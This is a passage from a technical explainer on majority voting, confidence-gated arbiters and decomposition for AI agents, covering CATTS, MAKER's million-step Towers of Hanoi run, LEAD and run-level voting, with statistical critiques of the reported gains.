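For the first vote, the entropy is $-(0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.33$. For the second, the four terms add up to $0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28$.

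The two measures usually agree, but they can rank votes differently. A five-to-five tie has an entropy of 0.69 and a margin of zero. If five samples agree and the other five all propose different actions, the entropy is 1.50 and the margin is 0.4. The second vote has the higher entropy, although it has a clear leader. With an entropy threshold of 0.7, the program would let the vote settle the tie, so the choice would be random. A margin threshold would catch the tie.

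Lee and colleagues tried seven thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8. With ten samples, the best entropy threshold gave 47.9% on WebArena-Lite, 4.7 points above the vote. Averaged over all the thresholds, CATTS scored 45.6%, 2.4 points above the vote. The average is the fairer figure because they found the best threshold on the same 165 tasks they used to report the result. Their recommended default of 0.5 gave 45.5% with entropy and 44.8% with the margin.

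The savings in tokens also need a closer look. Lee and colleagues compare three results with the 920,000 tokens per task that a ten-sample vote used:

| Method | Success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.2% | 920,000 |
| Arbiter at every step | 44.0% | 762,000 |
| CATTS with entropy, best threshold | 47.9% | 745,000 |
| CATTS with the margin, best threshold | 47.9% | 405,000 |

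Gating cannot reduce the number of candidates, because the program needs all of them to compute how much they disagree. Runs with the arbiter used fewer tokens than runs that only voted, even though the arbiter adds a call to each step. It would explain this if the runs with the arbiter took fewer steps.

Most of the 56% saving in the last row comes from halving the number of candidates, since the figure of 405,000 tokens fits five samples. In the full results, the margin rule reached 47.9% with 5 samples and with 20, but no more than 46.1% with 10. On another model, with five samples for each method, CATTS used 410,000 tokens and the vote used 420,000.

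### How much 165 tasks can show

A success rate $p$ measured on $n$ tasks has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.432 \times 0.568}{165}} = 0.039$$

or 3.9 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 5.5 points if the two sets of tasks are unrelated, so it would have to reach about 11 points to be twice its standard error. No difference between methods on WebArena-Lite comes close. The gain from voting over ten samples is 4.4 points, the gain from the arbiter is 0.8, and the gain from CATTS at its best threshold is 4.7.

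That test is too strict, because every method attempted the same tasks. If one method solves $b$ tasks that the other fails, and fails $c$ that the other solves, the difference in success across $n$ tasks has a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. On the same benchmark, Gan and colleagues added written guidance to their agent's prompt, and it solved 20 tasks that it had failed before and failed 14 that it had solved. The gain was 3.6 points, with a standard error of 3.5, and the probability of so large a difference by chance was 0.39 under an exact test. With the same number of changed outcomes, a gain of 4.7 points would be only 1.3 times its standard error. Averaging over several runs, as Lee and colleagues did for the vote, reduces the error from random sampling but not the error from having only 165 tasks.

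The threshold tables show how much scores vary by chance, because some settings that look different are the same rule. Three samples can split only 3–0, 2–1 or 1–1–1, so at every threshold from 0.2 to 0.6, on either entropy or the margin, the program calls the arbiter unless all three agree. Those ten settings repeat one experiment, and their scores range from 43.0% to 46.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. With that much variation, the best of seven equally good settings will beat their average by about 1.7 points. The best entropy threshold with ten samples beat the average of its seven by the same 1.7 points.

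The same reasoning undermines the main comparison between CATTS and the arbiter. With ten samples, the smallest possible disagreement, 9–1, has an entropy of 0.33. At the best threshold of 0.2, the program therefore calls the arbiter on every vote that is not unanimous, including the 9–1 vote on meat substitutes that CATTS was supposed to protect. When the vote is unanimous, the arbiter would have only one candidate to choose from. So the best version of CATTS makes the same choices as an arbiter at every step, yet CATTS scored 47.9% and the arbiter 44.0%. The gap must come from chance or another difference between the experiments.

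Of the 42 settings with 3, 5 or 10 samples, 18 in effect use the arbiter whenever the samples disagree, and their success rate averaged 44.8%. The other 24 leave at least some strong majorities to the vote and averaged 45.1%. This small difference gives little reason to think that protecting strong majorities is what raises success.

The evidence for a gain over plain voting is stronger. Of the 56 settings in the tables, 51 beat a vote over the same number of samples, and the settings averaged 44.9%, compared with 42.5% for the vote. Random variation in sampling is unlikely to produce such a consistent advantage. But all 56 settings use the same 165 tasks and the same four baselines, so the advantage may be larger or smaller on other websites.

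The clearest effect of adding votes in the whole study was a drop on Online-Mind2Web, from 22.6% to 15.1%. That benchmark has 300 tasks, so the standard error of the drop is about 3.2 points. The drop is 2.4 times the standard error, which passes even the strict test.

Errors in the scoring add to the uncertainty. When Gan and colleagues checked failed runs by hand, they found that the automatic checker had wrongly rejected 9 to 14 completed tasks in each of four settings, which lowered the measured success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 points. Many of these tasks had the right answer in the wrong format. In one comparison, two versions of the agent had the same score from the checker, but the human reviewers counted three more successes for one of them. Voting on the wording of a final answer could change how often the checker accepts it without changing how often the agent is right.

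On GoBrowse, CATTS scored 90.2% with entropy and 90.4% with the margin, compared with 88.0% for majority voting. The language model that graded these runs agrees with human graders about 90% of the time, so it disagrees with them about as often as the agent fails. This makes a gain of two points hard to interpret.

### Other models and a later replication

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues repeated the WebArena-Lite experiment with two other models. The table shows success with five samples per step, using the margin and the default threshold of 0.5 for CATTS:

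| Model | Majority vote | Arbiter at every step | CATTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.8% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.2% | 43.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 34.5% | 35.8% | 40.6% |

An arbiter at every step scored higher than the vote on two of the models and tied with it on GPT-OSS-120B. CATTS scored highest on all three, which supports the view that using an arbiter on contested steps works better than voting alone. The size of the gain over voting is uncertain. It was 1.8 points (three tasks) on Gemini and 6.1 points (ten tasks) on Qwen, where voting scored 34.5%, the same as one sample per step. With a threshold of 0.2, CATTS on Qwen again amounts to using the arbiter on every disagreement, and it scored 38.8%, three points above the result listed for the arbiter at every step.

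An independent test followed in November 2026. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bel*, applied voting and CATTS to three small models that operate phones, websites and desktop programs from screenshots. They used recorded steps instead of live tasks. At each step a model produced one greedy action and eight random samples, and an action counted as right if it matched the recorded one closely enough. The table shows the average share of steps that were right across six test sets:

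| Method | GUI-R1-3B | GUI-R1-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 60.7% | 65.4% | 46.7% |
| Majority vote | 61.5% | 65.5% | 48.3% |
| CATTS | 61.7% | 65.9% | 51.8% |
| Bel | 65.4% | 68.2% | 58.8% |

CATTS scored higher than voting by 0.2 and 0.4 points with the two models trained to operate screens, and by 3.5 points with the general-purpose model. On two further tests, which ask the model to click on a described element, CATTS scored lower than voting with all three models, by 0.1 to 4.4 points. Increasing the number of samples to 16 did little to improve voting.

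These results contradict Lee and colleagues less directly than they may seem to. The arbiter was the same small model that had proposed the actions, and a 3-billion-parameter model is probably a worse judge of a web page than a 120-billion-parameter one. Each recorded step also has only one accepted action, so a different but equally good choice counts as an error. Tests on single steps cannot show whether a better choice early in a run prevents later mistakes. Fan and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, although they chose the threshold for CATTS on the same development data as their own.

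Results from a rival method, Bel, suggest why an arbiter that reads a list of candidates gains so little. At least one candidate was correct on far more steps than the greedy action was, so the difficulty lay in recognising the correct one. Bel draws each proposed click as a red circle on its own copy of the screenshot and asks a separate model, Jev, for the probability that the action is correct. It replaces the greedy action only if that action scores below a threshold and another candidate scores higher by a set margin. Most of the gain disappeared when Jev read the actions only as text. Adding the screenshot and the click's coordinates recovered more of it, but only the drawn circle gave the full gain. In live tests on Android emulators, Bel completed more tasks than majority voting for both models and on both benchmarks. It needs an average of 4.7 extra model calls per step and depends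 on a commercial model.

A program can also decide when to get a second opinion without taking a vote. In *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026), the agent lists a few candidate actions with its confidence in each, and a trained judge chooses among them only if that confidence is below a threshold. In one example, the agent favored scrolling through a long list of recipes, but the judge chose the search button, and the agent went on to complete the 21-step task. This rule avoids the extra computation of repeated sampling, but it relies on the model's stated confidence, which can be high for a wrong action, just as samples can agree on one.

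## Voting on very small steps in a very long task

Voting at every step of web tasks removed only about a tenth of the errors. But in November 2025 a system called MAKER completed a task of more than a million steps without error, using voting at each step. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, describe it in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*.

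The task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves. Researchers at Apple had found that leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but failed almost every time with more. MAKER solved it with 20 disks using gpt-4.1-mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model.

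A few lines of ordinary code can also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues chose it because they wanted to test whether a language model can carry out a long procedure without a mistake, and because they could check every move against the known solution.

### One model call per move

MAKER makes a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a standard strategy, the previous move and the current position, written as three lists of numbered disks. The strategy is to move the smallest disk clockwise to the next peg if the previous move did not move it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. The model reasons in writing, then gives the next move and the resulting position. A program copies both into the next prompt and discards the reasoning.

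The prompt at move 900,000 is therefore no longer than the prompt at move 2, with no long history to confuse the model. In tests on random steps, the error rate per move hardly changed as the puzzle grew. The model also has to write out the position of all 20 disks, and an error there would spoil every later move, so the program counts two samples as agreeing only if both the move and the position match.

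### First-to-ahead-by-k voting

The program samples answers for each step until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other, so the number of samples can vary from step to step. With $k = 3$, a score of 3–0 or 4–1 settles a step, but 3–1 does not.

To find the probability that the right answer wins, suppose that a sample is right with probability $p$ and that every wrong sample gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote. Take any order of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead, such as right, wrong, right, right, right for $k = 3$. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and every wrong one for a right one, gives an order that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The first order contains $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second. That ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the ratio between the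 right answer's total chance of winning and the wrong answer's. The two chances add up to 1, which gives

$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

A task of $s$ steps succeeds only if every vote is right. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the probability of that is

$$P_{\text{task}} = \left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

Suppose a model is right on 99% of steps, so $(1-p)/p$ is 1/99. With $k = 3$, a vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps. The 20-disk puzzle then has about 1.08 wrong votes on average, and the chance of finishing without an error is about 0.34. With $k = 4$, a vote goes wrong about once in 96 million steps, and that chance rises to about 0.99.

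This extra reliability requires few samples. When samples are mostly right, a step takes about $k/(2p-1)$ of them on average, or about 4.1 with $k = 4$. A fixed vote over five samples would use more calls and almost certainly fail, because it accepts a wrong answer whenever three of the five are wrong, which would happen about ten times in a million steps. The first-to-ahead-by-k rule keeps sampling when the vote is that close.

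### How many votes a longer task needs

With a model that is right 99% of the time, each increase of 1 in $k$ makes wrong votes about 99 times rarer, so the system can complete a task about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The required $k$ therefore grows with the logarithm of the task's length. For a target success rate $t$, it is approximately the first whole number that satisfies

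$$k \ge \frac{\ln s - \ln(-\ln t)}{\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)}$$

The table gives the values for a 95% chance of completing the whole task without an error.

| Steps in the task | 10% of samples wrong | 1% wrong | 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 million | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 11 | 6 | 4 |

The total number of model calls is roughly $s \times k$, so it grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. A program can request the first $k$ samples of a step at the same time, so a longer task doesn't have to take more time per step.

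Meyerson and colleagues used these formulas to choose a model before paying for the full run. They measured each model's error rate on random steps and estimated the cost of a 95% chance of success. The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected cost of the commercial models. Even a reasoning model that made no mistakes would have cost more, because its higher price would apply to each of a million calls. They set $k$ to 3, which is enough for a 95% chance of success if fewer than about 0.36% of samples are wrong.

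### Why one vote should not cover many moves

The program could instead ask each sample for a block of $m$ moves and vote on the whole block. Meyerson and colleagues estimate the cost of the full task as

$$\text{cost} \approx \frac{c\,s\,k}{p^{\,m-1}(2p-1)}$$

where $c$ is the cost of generating one move. The term $p^{m-1}$ makes long blocks expensive. With $p = 0.99$, blocks of 10 moves raise the cost by about 9%, and blocks of 100 moves make it 2.7 times as high. Blocks of 1,000 moves make it about 23,000 times as high.

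Voting on blocks of 1,000 moves takes many samples because a vote needs several that match exactly, and a sample gets all 1,000 moves right only about once in 23,000 attempts. Nearly all the other samples are useless because they go wrong in different ways. Longer blocks require fewer votes in total, so $k$ can be slightly smaller, but this saves very little by comparison. The formula even makes long blocks look better than they are, because it counts only one wrong answer as a rival, while a block of 1,000 moves can go wrong at any of 1,000 places.

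### Discarding suspect outputs

MAKER also discards some samples before the vote, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. It rejects any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The format check requires a move of three whole numbers and a position in which each of the 20 disks appears exactly once. The program draws a new reply to replace a rejected one and doesn't try to repair it. If a share $v$ of replies pass the checks, the cost rises by a factor of $1/v$.

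Replies of up to about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 0.1% of the time, while longer ones were wrong about 10% of the time. In one long reply, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 lay on top of it. It found three legal moves where the strategy allows only one, and kept repeating the same reasoning until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens.

Such replies were so rare that removing them barely changed the average error rate, but it had a larger effect on shared mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been only one or two such steps in the whole puzzle. There were many more with the longer token limit, especially when a program tried to repair badly formatted replies. Discarding suspect replies reduced the number. This suggests that overlong and badly formatted replies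 tend to come from the same few steps, where they do the most harm to a vote.

### What the puzzle supplied

MAKER's puzzle avoided most of the difficulties of voting in web tasks. Each prompt contained a complete strategy, so the model never had to plan. The task was already divided into moves. Each step had exactly one right answer, so a program could compare samples as text without splitting votes between equivalent actions. The three lists of disks also gave the model everything it needed to know for each call, whereas the next click on a website may depend on pages that the agent saw ten steps earlier.

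Meyerson and colleagues' main requirement is that, at each step, the right answer is likely to appear among the samples and no wrong answer is more likely. No number of votes can reliably correct a step on which the model favours a wrong answer. For a 95% chance of finishing a million-step task, such steps must be rarer than about one in 20 million.

### How independent the errors were

The first evidence came from a test in which gpt-4.1-mini attempted each of 10,000 random steps twice. No step went wrong both times, which rules out the worst case, where the model always fails on the same steps. But the test covered only about 1% of the puzzle, so if the full puzzle had 50 unusually hard steps, the sample would probably have missed them all.

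The full run did contain one very hard step. The first three votes settled most steps, and the model was almost never wrong on them, but step 10,241 took 18 votes. The right answer won by exactly three votes over its nearest rival, so at least eight of the 18 must have been wrong. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of one in 1,000, the chance of that happening anywhere in the puzzle would be practically zero.

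In the published samples, the smallest disk had just moved, so the right move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. Two wrong samples instead moved disk 13 onto the peg that held disk 2, because both mistook the largest disk on that peg, at the bottom, for the top one. They wrote the new position differently, with disk 13 at the bottom of the peg in one and at the top in the other. Because MAKER votes on the move and the position together, these counted as separate answers and split the wrong votes. Both positions also had a larger disk on a smaller one, so a check for that rule would have rejected them, but the format check did not test for it.

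If a model is right 55% of the time on a step like this and gives the same wrong answer the other 45%, a vote with $k = 3$ gets the step right only 65% of the time. The system then finishes the puzzle without an error at most 65% of the time, however reliable the other million steps are. Meyerson and colleagues drew extra samples after step 10,241 was settled and found that the right answer's lead kept growing. They suggest rewording the prompt between samples so that the samples do not all start from the same confusing text.

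### A shorter puzzle that defeats voting

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested the same approach on a puzzle with far fewer moves and harder steps. Checkers Jumping uses a row of cells with red checkers on the left, the same number of blue ones on the right and one empty cell between them. The player swaps the two colours by sliding a checker into the empty cell or jumping it over one checker of the other colour. With $n$ checkers of each colour, the solution takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves, or 195 when $n = 13$.

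As in MAKER, each call received a strategy and the current position, and returned one move and the new position. The voting version accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead, and did not discard suspect replies. The table shows the percentage of 50 runs that completed the puzzle. LEAD is Pushkin and Abbé's own method.

| Model | Checkers per colour | Moves | One sample per step | Voting | LEAD |
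|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 14 | 224 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 15 | 255 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
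| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 16 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Voting sometimes worked almost perfectly. It raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 4% to 96% with 16 checkers per colour, and Qwen's from 0% to 100% with 14. In other cases it had no effect. GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 14 and 16 checkers but mostly failed with 13, 15 and 17, so the number of moves cannot determine whether it succeeds.

With 11 checkers, o4-mini completed 14% of runs using one sample per step. If errors were spread evenly over the 143 steps, that would correspond to 98.6% accuracy on each step, and the formula for the whole task predicts that voting would then succeed in more than 99.9% of runs. Voting succeeded in 76%. A similar result would occur if nearly all the errors fell on six or seven steps, each of which the model got right about three quarters of the time.

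Pushkin and Abbé measured the errors by sampling each step 25 times in Towers of Hanoi and 50 times in Checkers Jumping. In Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any step. In Checkers Jumping it was almost always right on most steps, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time once there were 12 checkers per colour. GPT-5.2 was also wrong more than half the time on some steps with 15 checkers per colour.

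As with single questions, more votes can make this kind of step less reliable. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The right answer wins 23% of the time with $k = 3$ and 2% of the time with $k = 10$. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) bounds how fast this happens when the number of votes is fixed. If the probabilities of the right answer and a rival differ by $\delta$, the less likely of the two ties or leads after $N$ votes with probability at most $e^{-N\delta^2/2}$.

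The hard steps differed from one model to another, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that samples from several models might help. They did not test this.

### What made the steps hard

The models usually chose the right move and then made a mistake when writing out the new position. On its hardest steps, o4-mini left out one red checker from a long row of them, and GPT-5.2 added an extra blue one. In 100 samples of one hard step, GPT-5.2 gave one answer 78 times and another 22 times, so the wrong votes were not spread over many answers. In Towers of Hanoi every disk has its own number, which probably makes positions easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers or the cells but did not test this.

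They also doubt that MAKER's rules for discarding replies would catch such errors, because the model can be confident in a wrong position, but their own examples suggest otherwise. A missing or extra checker gives a board with the wrong number of cells, which a program can detect by counting. MAKER's format check already does the equivalent for disks. If 78% of the samples at a step had the wrong length and the rest were right, discarding the wrong ones would leave only right answers to vote on, though that step would need about 4.5 times as many samples as usual. A length check would not catch a wrong move that produces a valid board.

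Many agents do not have this problem. When an agent clicks a link, the website produces the next page, so the agent does not have to write it out. Pushkin and Abbé ruled out tools to study the models alone, although they note that the same models can write a program that solves the puzzle. For most agents, the hard steps are more likely to be ones where the model picks the wrong action.

### Reaching the same step from an earlier position

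LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition) uses a two-stage vote. First the program draws one-move samples for the current step, as many as there are checkers of each colour. If they all agree, it accepts the answer. If any differ, it asks the model to write the next eight moves and positions in a single reply, called a rollout.

Some rollouts start from the current position, and others start one move earlier. The program discards any rollout that starts earlier and does not repeat the move the program has already made. Each remaining rollout counts as one vote for its version of the current step, and the program keeps collecting votes until one version is three votes ahead.

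Starting rollouts a few moves earlier can correct errors that more votes cannot, because it changes the question the model answers. In the 15-checker puzzle, GPT-5.2's hardest step was number 63. The model got that step right 50% of the time when rollouts started there, 74% of the time when they started one move earlier, and every time when they started two or three moves earlier. The difficulty seems to come from having to begin at that position.

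Filtering the rollouts helps further. When GPT-5.2 got the first move of a rollout right, it nearly always got the following moves right too, so almost every rollout that starts one move earlier and passes the filter should be right about step 63. Each round of voting takes one vote from each starting point, so the wrong answer should get at most one of the two votes and never lead by three, whereas votes taken only from step 63 would be about as likely to be wrong as right.

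Looking ahead can also help the model detect a mistake when a later move turns out to be impossible. For o4-mini, the longer replies were slightly less accurate on easy steps but more accurate on the hardest ones, so LEAD uses them only when the one-move samples disagree.

Pushkin and Abbé removed one part of the method at a time to see which mattered:

| Version | o4-mini, 13 checkers | GPT-5.2, 15 checkers |
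|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76% | 100% |
| Rollouts no longer than the vote needs | 28% | 32% |
| No filtering of rollouts | 52% | 80% |
| Rollouts from the current position only | 0% | 60% |

All three parts helped in these two cases. Starting from different positions mattered most for o4-mini. For GPT-5.2, rollout length mattered most, although starting from one further position back fully made up for short rollouts.

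With 13 checkers, o4-mini used about 7.0 million tokens per solution with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million with ordinary voting. Where ordinary voting already worked, LEAD helped little or not at all, and Qwen did worse with LEAD than with ordinary voting on the 14-checker puzzle.

In the first stage, all the samples can also agree on the same wrong answer. If a model gave one wrong answer 95% of the time, 17 samples would all agree on it 42% of the time, and in those cases the program would not reach the second stage. Pushkin and Abbé found that this would have reduced success almost to zero for GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers and Qwen with 16. For those two puzzles they increased the first stage to 70 samples, drawn with replacement from a stored set of 70. GPT-5.2 then used about 43.5 million tokens per solution, 21 times as many as ordinary voting. They made this change in response to failures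 on the same puzzles they report, so the 80% and 60% in the table may be too high.

### Tasks that do not come divided into steps

Most real tasks do not come with a strategy and a list of tiny steps. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes MAKER as a way to carry out a known plan without mistakes, and names planning and generating ideas as the next things to break into small parts.

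In a first experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had the model divide up the work as well. Several calls separately propose a way to split a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the answers, and other calls vote on the best proposal. The program splits each part in the same way, down to a fixed depth, then solves the smallest parts and combines the results, voting again at each stage. With gpt-4.1-mini and enough votes, this solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers, well above a single agent. But methods for splitting up multiplication are centuries old, and the model has probably seen many examples, so the experiment does not show whether a model can find good steps for a task without a textbook method.

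In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) apply a similar design to business tasks such as checking invoices and routing customer requests. Their work comes from Lyzr, a company that builds agents. A planner divides the task into small actions, and the system draws five samples from different models for each one. A program groups the answers by their embeddings and draws more samples, up to 13, if the largest group has less than 60% of the votes. They report that this reduces the error rate per action from 5% to 0.11% with five samples, and to 3.4 in a million with up to 13.

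These figures are hard to accept. The result for five samples almost exactly matches the 0.116% given by the formula for independent errors, yet Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of different models. In their own model of shared errors, a correlation of $\rho$ leaves an error rate of at least $\rho p$, however many samples vote. With $\rho = 0.08$ and $p = 0.05$, that is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors in a million. Grouping by embeddings could also merge invoice totals that differ by one digit.

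Dividing a task as finely as possible may also not be best. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested this without voting on 40 made-up cross-border sales, each repeated five times. The agents had to make five decisions about value-added tax, including which country's rules applied. A single worker making all five decisions was right 72.0% of the time, five workers making one decision each were right 77.0% of the time, and two intermediate arrangements were each right 83.0% of the time. The single worker's first mistake was most often in choosing the country, while the five workers' first mistake was most often in the last decision, which depends on all the others. With only 40 cases, the difference between the intermediate and finest arrangements could be due to chance.

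Each division also requires one call to pass what it knows to the next. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model this as a trade-off in which a fresh call avoids the errors that come from a long context but loses whatever the previous call leaves out of its summary. Dividing a task helps once it is long enough for the first effect to outweigh the second. They tested this with one language model on the task of reconciling a ledger of transactions. From separate measurements of the two effects, they predicted that agents handling five transactions each would do better than a single agent on ledgers of more than about 10 transactions. The divided version did do better on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100, and its success rate was within nine points of the prediction each time. They did not test ledgers short enough to show where the advantage begins.

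Towers of Hanoi avoids the second effect almost entirely, because three short lists describe the position exactly. A web agent's summary of the pages it has visited can leave out a detail that a later step needs, and then every sample in that step's vote lacks it.

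## Voting on the results of complete runs, and abstaining when they disagree

A run-level vote avoids having to divide a task into steps small enough to vote on, which is often the hard part. The agent attempts the whole task several times from the same starting point, and a program compares only the results.

### Which results a program can compare

If the task is a question, the program counts final answers. If the task is a refund, each run needs its own copy of the shop's database, and two runs agree if they changed the same records in the same way. The program has to ignore details that differ every time, such as the refund's time and reference number, or no two runs will match. It can then make the winning change in the real database. If the task is to fix a bug, the program compares patches, which list the lines of code that each run added and removed.

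Many tasks have no result of this kind. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) ran research agents eight times per question on six benchmarks. They could take a majority vote on the three benchmarks that ask for one short answer, but not on the one that asks for a complete list of items or the two that ask for long written responses.

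### An early success on science questions

*Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, December 2024) reports the most favourable results for run-level voting. It tested agents on two sets of multiple-choice biology questions. SeqQA questions are about laboratory work with DNA, such as how many pieces an enzyme will cut a sequence into, and the agent has software tools to work out the answers. LitQA2 questions require the agent to find a particular passage in the scientific literature. The main agent ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model that the team had trained on successful runs.

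A vote over 32 runs raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both sets. On SeqQA, a model that answered without tools gained only about 10 points, from a much lower starting accuracy. The first four runs produced most of the gain, but accuracy on SeqQA kept rising slowly, from 86% with 32 runs to 89% with 945. A small model makes this many runs affordable. At the prices of the time, 945 runs of the Llama agent cost about $0.62 per question, while 32 runs of an agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $2.24.

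Part of these gains comes from dropping, before the vote, every run in which the agent chose the "unsure" option or failed to submit an answer. Suppose an agent is right in 65% of runs, wrong in 20% and gives no answer in 15%. A program that simply reran the agent until it answered would be right 65/85, or 76%, of the time, a gain of 11 points without any vote. The LitQA2 test also had only 49 questions, so 20 points is about ten questions.

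Narayanan and colleagues suggest that agents gain more from voting than single model calls do because agents' runs vary more. This explanation is incomplete, because variation helps only if the right answer is still the most common one.

### Small gains from voting, larger ones from abstaining

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, by Aman Mehta of Snowflake, found much less benefit from voting. Mehta gave four models 200 questions from HotpotQA. At each step the agent could search ten short passages, read one, or give its answer, and it took about five steps per question on average. Each model attempted every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Mehta then drew smaller sets of runs at random from the ten to simulate votes of different sizes.

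The same runs can also serve as an agreement filter, which answers only if the runs agree and otherwise abstains. This filter acts only on finished results, unlike a rule that checks the vote margin at each step. The table shows percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, one run | Vote over 3 runs | Vote over 10 runs | Accuracy when all 3 agree | Coverage when all 3 must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 83.5 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
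| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 75.6 | 78.0 | 87.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 72.3 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 64.7 |

Voting over three runs added 0.1 to 2.0 points. Answering only when all three runs agreed added 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but 1.2 for Gemini 3 Pro.

The filter's higher accuracy applies only to the questions it answers. Out of 100 questions, a three-run vote with Claude gets about 82 right and 18 wrong. The filter gets about 54 right and 8 wrong, and abstains on 38. The vote would have been right on about 28 of those 38, or 73%. That share is about 70% for GPT-5 and Gemini and 62% for Llama, so the filter sends a person many questions that the agent would have got right. With Claude, abstaining is worthwhile if handing over a question is less than about a quarter as bad as a wrong answer, which is likely for a large payment and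 unlikely for a restaurant suggestion.

A stricter filter helps only a little. Requiring five runs to agree raised GPT-5's accuracy to 90.2% and lowered its coverage to 48.1%. For Claude, accuracy rose by 0.6 points and coverage fell by 6.4. Most of the remaining errors are answers the agent gives nearly every time.

Three runs are also too few to measure how consistent an agent is on a particular question. If it gives one answer 70% of the time, three runs will all give that answer 34% of the time. Mehta uses a standard bound for this uncertainty. With $k$ runs, the measured share of the most common answer lies within

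$$\epsilon_k = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2k}}$$

of its true share with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a probability of 95%, $\epsilon_k$ is 0.78 with three runs, which rules out almost nothing, 0.43 with ten and 0.30 with 20.

### Tasks that are wrong every time

To explain the difference between voting and filtering, Mehta sorts the questions by consistency and correctness. A question counts as consistent if its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they followed at least four. It counts as right or wrong depending on whether its most common answer is correct. The table gives the percentage of questions in each group and omits those with exactly three sequences.

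| Group | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, right | 67.5 | 61.5 | 25.0 | 52.0 |
| Consistent, wrong | 10.0 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| Inconsistent, right | 10.5 | 7.5 | 38.0 | 14.0 |
| Inconsistent, wrong | 5.5 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 19.0 |

Neither voting nor filtering helps when the agent gives the same wrong answer in every run, since the vote returns that answer and the filter accepts it. When the runs disagree, the filter can abstain and the vote may pick the right answer. Llama had the most questions on which its runs disagreed but the most common answer was right, and it gained the most from voting.

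Mehta treats the consistently wrong group as the limit on what filtering can achieve, but this table counts sequences of actions, while the filter compares answers. Gemini's three runs agreed on a wrong answer for about 17% of all questions, compared with about 7% for each of the other models. Yet its consistently wrong group is no larger than Claude's, so many of its runs must have reached the same wrong answer through different sequences of actions.

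This undercuts Mehta's explanation for Gemini's poor result, that Gemini answers many questions consistently but wrongly relative to those it answers inconsistently but correctly. That ratio is lower for Gemini than for Claude or GPT-5. A filter based on actions would have suited Gemini better. On the 61% of questions where its ten runs followed at most two sequences, it was right 86.5% of the time.

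### Do early mistakes explain the small gains?

According to Mehta, voting helps agents less than it helped with single answers because early wrong actions, such as searching for the wrong person, make an agent's errors systematic.

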